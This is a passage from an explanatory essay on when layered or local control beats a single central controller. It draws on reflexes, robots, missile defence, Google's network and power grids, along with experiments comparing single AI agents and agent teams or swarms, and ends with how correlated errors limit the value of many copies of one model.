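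A mountain biker, for example, has to correct for bumps, which come without warning, and follow a trail that is visible in advance. The table applies the formula to each job and adds the two errors. The assumptions are that λ is 0.1, that the rider can see 100 time steps ahead, that bumps and bends are equally large, and that only the nerves cause delay.

| Nerve delay for bumps | Nerve delay for the trail | Smallest possible worst-case error |
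|---|---|---|
| 3.8 steps | 3.8 steps | 10.4 |
| 5.3 steps | 5.3 steps | 9.8 |
| 90 steps | 90 steps | 90.0 |
| 3.8 steps | 90 steps | 7.1 |

If the same kind of nerve handles both the bumps and the trail, a delay of 5.3 steps is best. Using fast nerves for the bumps and slow, accurate ones for the trail reduces the error by another 27% without adding nerve tissue. The slow nerves' delay does no harm because the rider sees each bend long before reaching it.

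Nakahira and colleagues tested the idea on four people, who used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. A motor sometimes jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. The participants faced bumps alone, bends alone, and then both together. If separate layers deal with bumps and bends, the error with both should be about the sum of the errors with each alone. The measured error and this sum had a correlation of 0.57 and did not differ significantly. In another experiment, the researchers delayed the effect of the wheel, made its settings coarser, or did both, and the errors again roughly added up.

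This weakly supports the model. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and an experiment with four participants could easily miss a real difference. The participants also sat still, whereas on a real trail the bumps would shake the rider's head and make the bends harder to see. Nakahira and colleagues acknowledge that the errors might not add together in that case. The mathematics is more convincing than the experiment because it shows why a mixed design works best whenever some disturbances come with warning and others don't.

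### From Brooks's robots to humanoids

Early mobile robots used a single cycle of sensing, planning and acting. A robot built a model of its surroundings, searched for a good plan and then carried it out. This took a lot of computing, and the plan could fail if the model was wrong or something moved.

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed building robots in layers that each connected sensors to motors. The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third made it explore. Each layer worked without those above it, but a higher layer could override a lower one. Genghis, a six-legged robot from Brooks's laboratory, walked over rough ground using 57 simple programs and no central model of the world.

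Sivitilli and colleagues list the strengths of this approach as speed, low computing needs and the ability to cope with change. Its weakness is that the robot tends to take whichever action looks best at the moment. If it always chooses the road that points most directly at its goal, it can get stuck in a dead end that a map would have shown. Brooks's robots were good evidence that a machine can move about without a central planner, but not that it can handle a long or complicated task without one.

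Later robots put planning back on top of the fast layers. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes how AI researchers moved towards hierarchical systems as they tried to produce a wider range of movements. One example is Helix, a control system that the American company Figure announced for its humanoid robots in 2025. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second. It passes a list of numbers to a model with 80 million parameters, which directs the robot's upper body 200 times a second. In 2026 Figure added an even smaller model that controls balance and the joints 1,000 times a second.

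If the large model updates eight times a second, the motor model produces 25 commands between updates and the balance model produces 125. The large model can choose which cup to pick up, but it updates too slowly to stop the robot from slipping. Figure trained the two original models together, so errors in movement also changed the large model. The robot makes decisions in several places but has one objective. Figure's description shows that the design works on its robots, but doesn't compare the design with a single model that has the same computing power.

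### Missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Its satellites and weapons would have had only minutes to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and decide which weapon should fire at which target. Early plans assumed tight coordination, with shared tracking data and a common plan for assigning targets across the whole battle.

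The Eastport Study Group, a panel of computer scientists that advised the programme, rejected this approach in 1985. It complained that contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and left the software until later, assuming that programmers could make any design work. Tight coordination would require software too complex to write and test with confidence, and damage to a few links could disable the whole defence. The group preferred a loose hierarchy, in which local battle groups would track and shoot at missiles largely by themselves while higher levels gave broad directions. Engineers could also add to such a system gradually.

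The group accepted that a looser design would use weapons less efficiently, and considered simpler software worth the loss. The size of the loss depends on how loose the design is, and a little local coordination can achieve most of what a central plan could. Suppose there are 1,000 missiles and every shot hits. A perfectly coordinated defence needs 1,000 shots. If battle groups coordinate internally but 10% of the missiles are within range of two groups that both fire at them, the defence needs 1,100. If 1,000 weapons each choose a target at random, about 368 missiles get through because no weapon fires at them.

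David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from the panel, rejected its hope that engineers could test one battle group and infer how the whole defence would perform. He objected that this works only if the battle groups are independent, whereas these would need to share data to track missiles and identify warheads. If the groups also ran identical software, a fault that disabled one could disable all of them in the same attack.

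His objection is a strong argument against any claim that dividing a system automatically makes it reliable. It doesn't weaken the case against tight coordination, since a central system would be even harder to test. The United States never built the defence on the scale then planned, so nobody found out how either design would have worked in a real attack.

### Google's network between data centres

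Central control clearly helped Google run the private network between its data centres. On most long-distance networks, each router chooses paths using information it exchanges with other routers, and operators leave much of the capacity idle in case a link fails. Google put typical use at 30–40% of capacity. In 2013 it reported that its own links averaged about 70% over long periods and that many ran at nearly 100%.

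The gain came from a central planner that distinguished urgent traffic from traffic that could wait. Suppose two links each have a capacity of 100 units, and either may fail. If all the traffic is urgent, neither link can safely carry more than 50 units, because if one failed, the other would have to carry everything. Now suppose each link carries 30 units of urgent traffic and 70 of backup copies, which can wait. If one link fails, the planner sends all 60 urgent units over the other and uses the remaining 40 for copies. Both links can therefore be full in normal times without putting the urgent traffic at risk.

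Even this design was layered. Switches at each site forwarded packets according to preinstalled rules, because consulting a distant computer about each packet would take too long. Controllers at each site managed the switches, and the central planner revised the division of traffic over longer periods. If the planner failed, engineers could switch to ordinary routing, which was less efficient but didn't need the planner.

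Growth then made the original arrangement too slow. In 2018 Google reported that traffic had increased a hundredfold in five years, while the number of sites had risen from 12 to 33. It had also raised its availability target from 99% to 99.99%, which cut the allowed downtime from about seven hours a month to about four minutes. The planner's computing time rose faster than the number of sites, so after a failure more traffic was lost before a new plan arrived. The tables storing the routes also began to run out of space.

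Google solved this by adding a level to the hierarchy. It divided large sites into groups of switches, but the central planner still treated each site as one unit. A separate calculation spread traffic among the groups inside a site and sent some of it from one group to another when a group had lost capacity. Google also divided the control software so that a fault would affect only part of the network. The central planner had less detail to process, which makes this a good example of Simon's near-decomposability. The planner needs the capacity of each site but not the details of which switch will carry the traffic.

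### Power grids

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current falls. Nakahira and colleagues mention grids as another system that combines fast control of frequency with slower control of power flows.

The fast response is local. Each participating power station measures the frequency where it is and raises its output in proportion to the drop:

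extra output = K × (50 − f),

where f is the frequency in hertz, 50 is the European standard and K depends on the station. In continental Europe, the stations together provide 3,000 megawatts when the frequency is 0.2 hertz too low, so their combined K is 15,000 megawatts per hertz. They have at most 30 seconds to respond in full. If a 1,000-megawatt station fails, the frequency settles about 0.07 hertz below normal, ignoring the small fall in demand that also helps. No station has to know which one failed.

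This rule stops the fall but can't return the frequency to 50 hertz, because the extra output would then drop to zero. A slower controller in each region has to change the stations' targets. It calculates

E = (actual exports − planned exports) + K_r × (f − 50),

where K_r is the region's share of K.

Suppose the failed station is in a region with a K_r of 3,000, and the other regions have 12,000 between them. The local response adds 200 megawatts inside the region and 800 outside, which flow in across its borders. For the region with the failure, E is −800 − 200 = −1,000, exactly the missing power. For the others, E is 800 − 800 = 0. Each controller therefore needs only the frequency and the flows across its borders to determine whether it must replace the missing power. The controller for the region with the failure sends new targets every few seconds and replaces the power over several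 minutes. Operators choose the cheapest mix of power stations more slowly still, from a few minutes to a day ahead.

Local rules can also make a failure worse. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage rose too high and safety devices disconnected power stations. Each device protected its own equipment, but the disconnections pushed the voltage higher, which triggered more disconnections. Fast local control is safe only if designers have worked out what happens when many local controllers react at once.

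### Bennett's argument from adaptability

Most of these systems use local control because it is fast or saves computation. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) that local control also helps a system adapt. He compares living things, in which cells, organs and whole organisms all adapt, with computers, in which adaptable software runs on fixed hardware. He also distinguishes delegating control from delegating work. A graphics chip does a lot of work but does nothing once removed from the computer, whereas a living cell removed from the body continues to pursue its own goals.

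The formal argument concerns policies, which are rules that limit what a system may do. Bennett calls a policy weaker if it permits more possible behaviours. Suppose several policies fit every case a system has met so far, and n other behaviours might turn out to be correct in new cases. If a policy permits k of those n, the probability that it also fits a larger task that includes the old cases is

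2^k/2^n.

With n = 10, a policy that permits eight of them has a probability of 1/4, and one that permits five has a probability of 1/32. The system should therefore choose the weakest policy that fits its experience. Bennett proves that a higher level can have more room to adapt only if the policies at the level below are weaker. He concludes that designers should delegate control as far as they can while keeping the parts aligned with the whole.

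Delegation also has a danger, which Bennett compares to cancer. If the constraints on a group become so tight that no policy satisfies them all, the group can continue only by losing a part, and the lost part may then pursue its own goals. He recommends removing every constraint that isn't needed to hold the system together.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Real tasks follow patterns, so a system that makes the right assumptions about them can do better than one that assumes as little as possible. The proofs deal with how many examples a system needs and leave out how it changes over time, so they don't show that local control takes less time to adapt. Bennett describes the results as purely theoretical.

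The proofs are also weaker evidence against a central controller than his conclusion suggests. They require the lower levels to be changeable, but don't require those levels to change themselves. An AI that studied the day's data and rewrote the software of all its robots every night would have adaptable lower levels and a single decision-maker. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes current AI systems as still largely lacking the flexibility of living things, but this could be due to how developers train AI as well as where it makes decisions.

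### Which limits will last

Some of these systems have layered control partly because their components are slow. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, while signals in optical fibre travel about 2 million times as fast. A robot could send every sensor reading to a processor in its head and get a reply in far less time than a human reflex takes. Humanoid robots still need a fast layer mainly because large models are slow to run, so faster chips could let one model do more of the work.

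Prediction can also make up for some delay. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* analyses controllers that use a copy of their own commands to predict the result before the sensors report it. Top table tennis players complete some strokes in less than 200 milliseconds, but what they see takes about 160 milliseconds to affect the arm, so they can't be steering the stroke mainly by sight. Prediction doesn't help with a push that nobody could foresee, which is why the calculated delays limit even a perfect central controller.

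The octopus's problem is harder to solve with faster hardware. If a planner checked every pose at ten positions per joint, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more joints. Better planning methods avoid checking every pose, but many do this by dividing the movement into parts. Google's planner had a similar difficulty between 2013 and 2018, because the network grew faster than computers improved.

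The case for local control in power grids holds even if communication is fast. The frequency is almost the same across a connected grid, so a power station can detect a distant failure from its own reading, much as Hayek's tin users could respond to a price. A central computer would add little in the first few seconds, and its links to the power stations might fail in the same emergency.

New hardware can even strengthen the case for local control by leaving less time to respond to a fault. When a power station fails, the energy stored in the remaining spinning generators slows the fall in frequency. Suppose a grid's generators store enough energy to supply its demand of 300 gigawatts for five seconds, and it loses 3 gigawatts of supply. If nothing responded, the frequency would at first fall by 0.05 hertz a second and take about four seconds to drop by 0.2 hertz. If solar panels and batteries,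 which have no spinning parts, replaced half of those generators, the same drop would take about two seconds, unless engineers programmed the new equipment to respond to its own frequency readings.

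## What experiments with AI agents show about one agent and many

Experiments with agents built on language models test the question more directly than analogies with reflexes, routers and power stations. Researchers can give the same model the same tasks, first as one agent and then as a team. They have run many such experiments since 2025, with very different results. On one set of tasks the best team's success rate was 80% higher than a single agent's, and on another the worst team's was 70% lower. The outcome depends on the task and on what the experiment keeps equal between the single agent and the team.

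### Equal time, equal computing and equal context

Suppose an analyst wants facts from 60 annual reports. Each report is 10,000 tokens long, and an agent takes two minutes to read it. One agent finishes in two hours and uses 600,000 tokens. In a team of ten agents, each reads six reports, and combining the results takes another eight minutes and 120,000 tokens. The team finishes in 20 minutes and uses 720,000 tokens.

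| Kept equal | One agent | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (20 minutes) | reads 10 reports | reads 60 reports |
| Total computing (600,000 tokens) | reads 60 reports | reads 48 reports |
| Context per agent (100,000 tokens) | has 10 reports in view at once | has 60 reports in view at once |

A team of agents does better than a single agent if both have the same amount of time, because the team's members read at the same time. The team also does better if every agent has the same limit on its context, the text a model can take in at once, because each extra agent adds a context of its own. But if both have the same total amount of computing, the single agent does better, because it uses none of it on coordination.

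A team's advantage in context is smaller than it looks. If a question depends on two reports held by different agents, one agent still has to send the other a message. A single agent can also work past its context limit by writing notes, clearing its context and continuing from the notes. Those notes can lose details, just as messages between agents can.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

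Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the members work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. "Centralised" teams have a coordinator that hands out work and checks the results. Members of "decentralised" teams debate with one another, and "hybrid" teams have both a coordinator and direct messages between members. The study tested 260 combinations of design, model and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every design had the same prompts and tools.

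| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

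The financial tasks are easy to divide among several agents. One agent can study regulation and news, another can study the company's filings, and a third can study its operations. A coordinator can then combine their findings. A single agent went through these sources one at a time and covered them less thoroughly.

The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third, the only one needed, craft the wall.

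Teams of agents did well where the parts of the work depended little on each other, which fits Simon's idea of near-decomposability. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents, so neither had a general advantage.

Teams also used up their budget in conversation. The average budget was 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A single agent took about seven turns, which leaves some 670 tokens for each, while a hybrid team took 44 turns and had only about 110 tokens for each. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T for n agents with

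T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each turn soon becomes too short for much reasoning. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the gains for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro tailed off at a smaller team size.

The single agents and the teams may not have used equal amounts of computing. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but Kim and colleagues report about three times as many successes per token for the single agents. The teams therefore seem to have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the limit covered reasoning but not messages. If so, the gain in financial analysis is less impressive than it looks, and the losses in Minecraft are worse.

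### Two figures that need care

The most quoted figure from this experiment is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. The 17.2 is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Imas and colleagues repeat it as evidence that AI agents coordinate poorly.

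On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed 54% and decentralised teams 52%. Checking therefore removed the extra failures, and it made little difference whether a coordinator or the other members did it.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Such a limit is plausible because a high score leaves less room for improvement. The rule fitted 15 of 16 cases in the two sets of tasks they added later.

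The exact figure is much less certain. It is the ratio of two estimated effects, and the first can't be distinguished from zero. The second is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same set of tasks. The pattern also has exceptions. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent at command-line work, where it succeeded only 34% of the time.

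### One agent with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela controlled the amount of reasoning more directly. They used questions that require several linked facts, such as one asking for the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain film. A single agent and each team had the same reasoning budget, which the team had to divide among its members. The five kinds of team included one that worked through the question step by step, one that debated and one whose members had different roles.

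With a limit of 1,000 tokens, one agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The debating team, the best of the five, scored 38.8%. Dividing the tokens among several agents does little harm when there are more than enough of them. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the team with different roles 42.3%.

Although the limits were equal, with one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent produced only about half as much visible reasoning as the step-by-step team and still got more answers right. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent alone got 124 right, the team alone got 72, and both got 265. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes led it away from the question.

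A perfect judge choosing between the single agent's answer and the team's would have been right on 39% of the questions, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team. Adding a team can therefore help even if it is less accurate than the single agent, provided something can tell which answer is right.

Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that the agents had to work from. When they masked 70% of the tokens, or replaced them with random ones, the step-by-step team did better than the single agent. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted the same share, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. This suggests that a team is most useful when misleading material is hard to separate from the rest, and that extra length alone doesn't give it an advantage. But the test used one fairly small model, and random damage only roughly imitates what goes wrong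 over a long job.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes more generally when a team should do better than a single agent. Each step of a task fails with probability ε(c, b), where c is the amount of text in the agent's context and b is its thinking budget. The proofs in favour of a single agent assume that c does not affect this probability.

That assumption matters a lot in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time. If a crowded context lowers its accuracy to 99.5%, the figure falls below 1%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by handling each step separately, though few jobs have steps that are so easy to separate.

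A team can also make several independent attempts at the same step. The benefit then depends on how often the attempts fail together. Suppose each attempt fails 20% of the time, and 30% of those failures have a cause that affects every attempt, such as a fact that the model learned wrongly. A vote among many attempts can remove the other failures, but it can't bring the failure rate below

ρε = 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

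Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much they can gain from voting. Voting among enough parallel attempts will beat a single agent that still fails 10% of the time however long it thinks, but not one that cuts its failures to 4% by thinking longer.

### When groups become too large

In most of these experiments every agent could see the whole problem, but in *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) each agent saw only a small piece of a hidden national flag and was asked which country the flag belonged to. An agent that sees only white and red, for example, can't tell whether the flag is French or Peruvian. Two agents at a time then exchanged messages until the group agreed or time ran out.

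Groups of GPT-4o agents did best with 16 members. In one game with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. Larger groups settled on a wrong country less often but were more likely to end up divided.

This may be partly because each agent could remember only eight messages. Those could come from about half the other agents in a group of 16, but from only about an eighth of them in a group of 64. Local camps can then survive because their members mostly remember messages that match their own view.

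The score also penalises divided groups. It is the average share of agents that name the right country, so a group in which 60% correctly say France scores 0.6, even though a majority vote would give the right answer. The decline beyond 16 agents means that large groups were worse at reaching agreement, but it doesn't prove that they would make worse decisions.

Organisation mattered as well as size. In a version where all eight agents saw everyone's guesses, better instructions on how to weigh them raised the score from 0.54 to 0.81. In another version, a manager received reports from the eight agents but saw none of the flag itself. The manager was right 57% of the time using the newer GPT-5.4 and about 48% of the time using GPT-4o. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying these results directly to AI agents in use. A central controller with all the pieces could also put the flag together,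 but the rules of the game prevent this.

Other experiments have found that small groups capture most of the benefit:

- *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested 13 models in teams of up to 30. Agents improved their answers almost as much after seeing one other agent's answer as after seeing 29.
- *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of three and five on a logic puzzle. Their final scores were 0.789 and 0.798, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
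- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building apps used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. This measures cost per agent, not the quality of the apps.

### Cursor's two swarms

Companies report good results from much larger groups, often called swarms, but with fewer experimental controls. Cursor, which makes programming software, had built a swarm that could write a web browser, though not a polished one. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor then asked an old and a new version of its swarm to recreate the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Cursor gave the agents no access to the internet or the original code, and didn't tell them it would grade their work on a standard set of millions of database queries.

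After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on which models it used, while the old swarm passed between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm eventually passed all the tests.

Both swarms had planners, which divide up the work, and workers, which write the code. The old swarm failed mainly at coordination. Using xAI's Grok 4.5, it saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's rate. Those changes caused more than 70,000 conflicts, including 7,771 in a single file that involved 1,173 agents. Planners with no information about each other had the same component built several times. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

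Cursor made several changes that a human manager would recognise. Planners had to make sure that agents in different branches of the work did not decide the same question, and agents recorded design decisions in shared documents. When two workers changed the same code, a neutral third agent merged their changes. If a file became too large and heavily used, the system blocked new changes until another agent had split it. The resulting program was also much shorter. With one pair of models, the old swarm needed about 64,000 lines of code to pass every test, while the new one needed about 9,900.

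The choice of workers had a large effect on cost. A swarm that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went on workers. With Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper model for the workers, the total was $1,339, of which $411 went on workers. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task need the best model. But Kim and colleagues found that in web research, strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. Perhaps this is because a programmer can follow a detailed plan more easily than a researcher, who has to judge unexpected results.

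These are Cursor's own figures, and they compare one swarm with another. They are good evidence that organisation matters in a group of hundreds of agents, but Cursor published no scores for a single agent with the same budget.

### Kimi's swarm and the problem of re-reading

Lin suspects that a swarm helps mainly by making better use of context, rather than by working in parallel. The planner's context doesn't fill up with code, and each worker's context contains little besides its own task. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* makes a similar case in describing the agent swarm of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One agent directs the workers and gives each a slice of the material. The workers read their slices at the same time and send back only short summaries.

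Dividing the work among many agents can greatly reduce the total amount of reading if a single agent would otherwise keep rereading what it has already seen. Suppose a project has 1,000 files of 2,000 tokens each, and an agent rereads everything in its context whenever it opens a new file. By the end it has read about a billion tokens. If 100 agents read ten files each in the same way, they read about 11 million tokens in total. Storing some of the earlier processing reduces the difference, but the single agent still has to find what it needs among 2 million tokens.

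Here a swarm could outperform a single agent even with equal computing. Tran and Kiela's questions were too short for this effect to matter. As in other hierarchies, the summaries may hide a fault that depends on details in two different slices. Doubleword, a company, describes the design's advantages, but its account doesn't test them.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. That adds up to about a century of agent time.

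Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the model itself. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried this because such runs cost so much. The announcement therefore describes what OpenAI says a very strong model achieved with a swarm, but does not establish how much the swarm added.

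Anthropic has published a more informative comparison, again of its own model. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 5.5 improved most when the number of agents rose from one to ten, and much less after that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

### How quickly the returns fall

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has tried to measure how much faster swarms work when they have more agents. He uses a formula from economics, in which n agents work n^λ times as fast as one. A λ of 1 means that doubling the number of agents doubles the speed, while a λ of 0 means that extra agents add no speed. Understanding AI reports that he estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to economists' estimates for human teams.

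The total computing rises by a factor of n^(1 − λ), because the agents finish sooner but not n times sooner.

| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Computing if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Computing if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 630 times | 16 times |

Nobody has shown that these values hold for 10,000 agents. If they do, a single agent would have needed between one and six years to do what OpenAI's 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. A swarm of 1,000 would have taken between 12 and 18 days and used a third to a half as much computing as the 10,000. The single agent would therefore suit a user who cares only about cost, but a user with a deadline of a week would need the swarm of 10,000.

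Naam is more sceptical. He accepts that swarms solve many problems faster, but argues that they do little to help a model solve harder ones. On his reading of the experiments, the gains in difficulty are at best logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If each increase adds five percentage points, going from ten agents to 10,000 adds only 15. He thinks the gains may shrink faster than that, or stop.

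He mainly criticises forecasts in which AI researchers rapidly improve AI. One assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's values of λ, doubling the number of agents would make the work only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

Naam and Ord are partly measuring different things. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, even if the agents are still getting faster. Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. But experiments also need computer chips and time to run, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of poor coordination.

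The distinction between speed and ability also depends on the problem. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 are almost certain to produce one. The swarm then appears able to do something that a single agent can't. But if the solution needs an idea that the model lacks, a million copies may all fail.

Some evidence suggests that teams of agents do more than save time. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher on certain tests than single agents that had plenty of time and computing power. One task was completed only by a team. Teams had the greatest advantage in long tasks where agents could check their progress. The paper covers only a few examples, but speed alone does not easily explain them.

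### Training agents to work together

Nearly all the models in the earlier experiments had learned to work alone. Brown said that messages from other agents distracted them and that they seemed to prefer working by themselves. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called such cooperation very difficult to train. One problem, according to Imas and colleagues, is that agents easily settle into working separately on the whole task instead of dividing it.

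Trained agents can also choose their own organisation. In 2025 OpenAI was still presenting systems with fixed roles and a formal hierarchy, but its newer agents create a structure to suit the task. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches managers recalls expecting that people would need to design such organisations carefully, much like building a company, but now regards agents' ability to organise themselves as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

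Better training could raise Ord's λ, and it weakens the older evidence against teams. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and decided in advance how each team would communicate, so the models had to follow those rules even when the rules didn't suit the task. A team that chose its own structure could give a three-step job to one member. It would then do as well as a single agent, apart from the small amount of extra work needed to make that choice.

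## Whether many copies of one model amount to many minds

A swarm of 10,000 agents may be 10,000 copies of one model. The copies might judge independently, so that some notice mistakes that others make, or they might all make the same mistakes. They might also have separate aims or share one. People who prefer many small minds to one large one usually assume both independent judgement and separate aims, but copies of a model can lack either.

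### Why different minds help

In an essay for Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall argues that every way of thinking has biases that help with some problems and hinder with others. He cites a story by the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that he and the mathematician John Tukey counted differently in their heads. Feynman said the numbers to himself, so he could read while counting but couldn't talk. Tukey watched the numbers go by on an imaginary tape, so he could talk but couldn't read.

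Hall thought that no individual could have made all of humanity's inventions, because the biases behind some insights prevent others. Anyone who built a single superintelligence would have to choose its biases, or find a way to apply different ones to different problems, as markets and science already do. A large model could learn many methods and switch between them. But a thousand copies of it would know the same methods and tend to pick the same one for a given problem, so they wouldn't provide the variety that Hall's argument gives us reason to want.

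In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known model of this idea. It has 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random score. Each searcher has three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 9. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves to one with a higher score, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a team, another searcher then continues from that point, and the search ends when no member can find a higher score. Teams of ten searchers chosen at random scored higher on average than teams of the ten that had done best alone. The best searchers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

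Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random team almost always beats a team of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions already contain the result. One of them is that, for every point except the best, at least one searcher can find a better one. A large enough random team includes every type of searcher, so it never gets stuck. In the theorem, the team of the best individuals consists of copies of one searcher, so it gets stuck wherever that searcher would alone. Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness in a search, not of diversity.

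Her criticism is convincing against claims about human teams, since ten leading surgeons are not copies of one surgeon. It is less convincing for AI, because a company that runs its best model ten times has the kind of team that loses in the theorem. But the theorem doesn't show how much a mixed team gains in practice, or whether the gain makes up for including weaker members.

### One or two fallible deciders

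In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) studied how organisations should combine the decisions of people who make mistakes. Suppose a bank considers 200 projects. Half are good and would make £1 million each, and the rest would lose money. An official approves 80% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones. The bank can add a second official who is equally fallible and makes mistakes independently of the first. It must then decide whether a project needs both approvals or only one.

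| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Profit if a bad project loses £1 million | Profit if it loses £0.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 80 | 30 | £50 million | £65 million |
| Both must approve | 64 | 9 | £55 million | £59.5 million |
| Either can approve | 96 | 51 | £45 million | £70.5 million |

The bank should require both approvals if a bad project loses more than about £0.76 million. If it loses less, one approval should be enough. Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy, and they thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, also took account of the cost of each extra evaluation.

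The second official helps only because the two make different mistakes. If they were copies that always decided alike, every row of the table would be the same as the first. If their decisions were partly correlated, the benefit would be proportional to 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their decisions on projects of the same quality. With r = 0.9, requiring both approvals would raise the profit from £50 million to £50.5 million, compared with £55 million when r = 0.

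### How many judges a thousand copies are worth

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose N judges estimate a quantity, their errors all have the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of r. Each error then has a part that all the judges share, which accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and a part of its own. Averaging divides the variance of the separate parts by N but leaves the shared part as it was. The variance of the average, as a multiple of the variance of one judge, is therefore

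r + (1 − r)/N.

If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r = 0.5, the average of a thousand copies' judgements has 0.5005 times the error variance of a single copy. For two independent judges the figure is 0.5, so the thousand copies are equivalent to about two independent judges. A million copies would be barely better. In general, N judges are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, which approaches 1/r as N grows.

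| Correlation r | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 10 judges | Worth of 1,000 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

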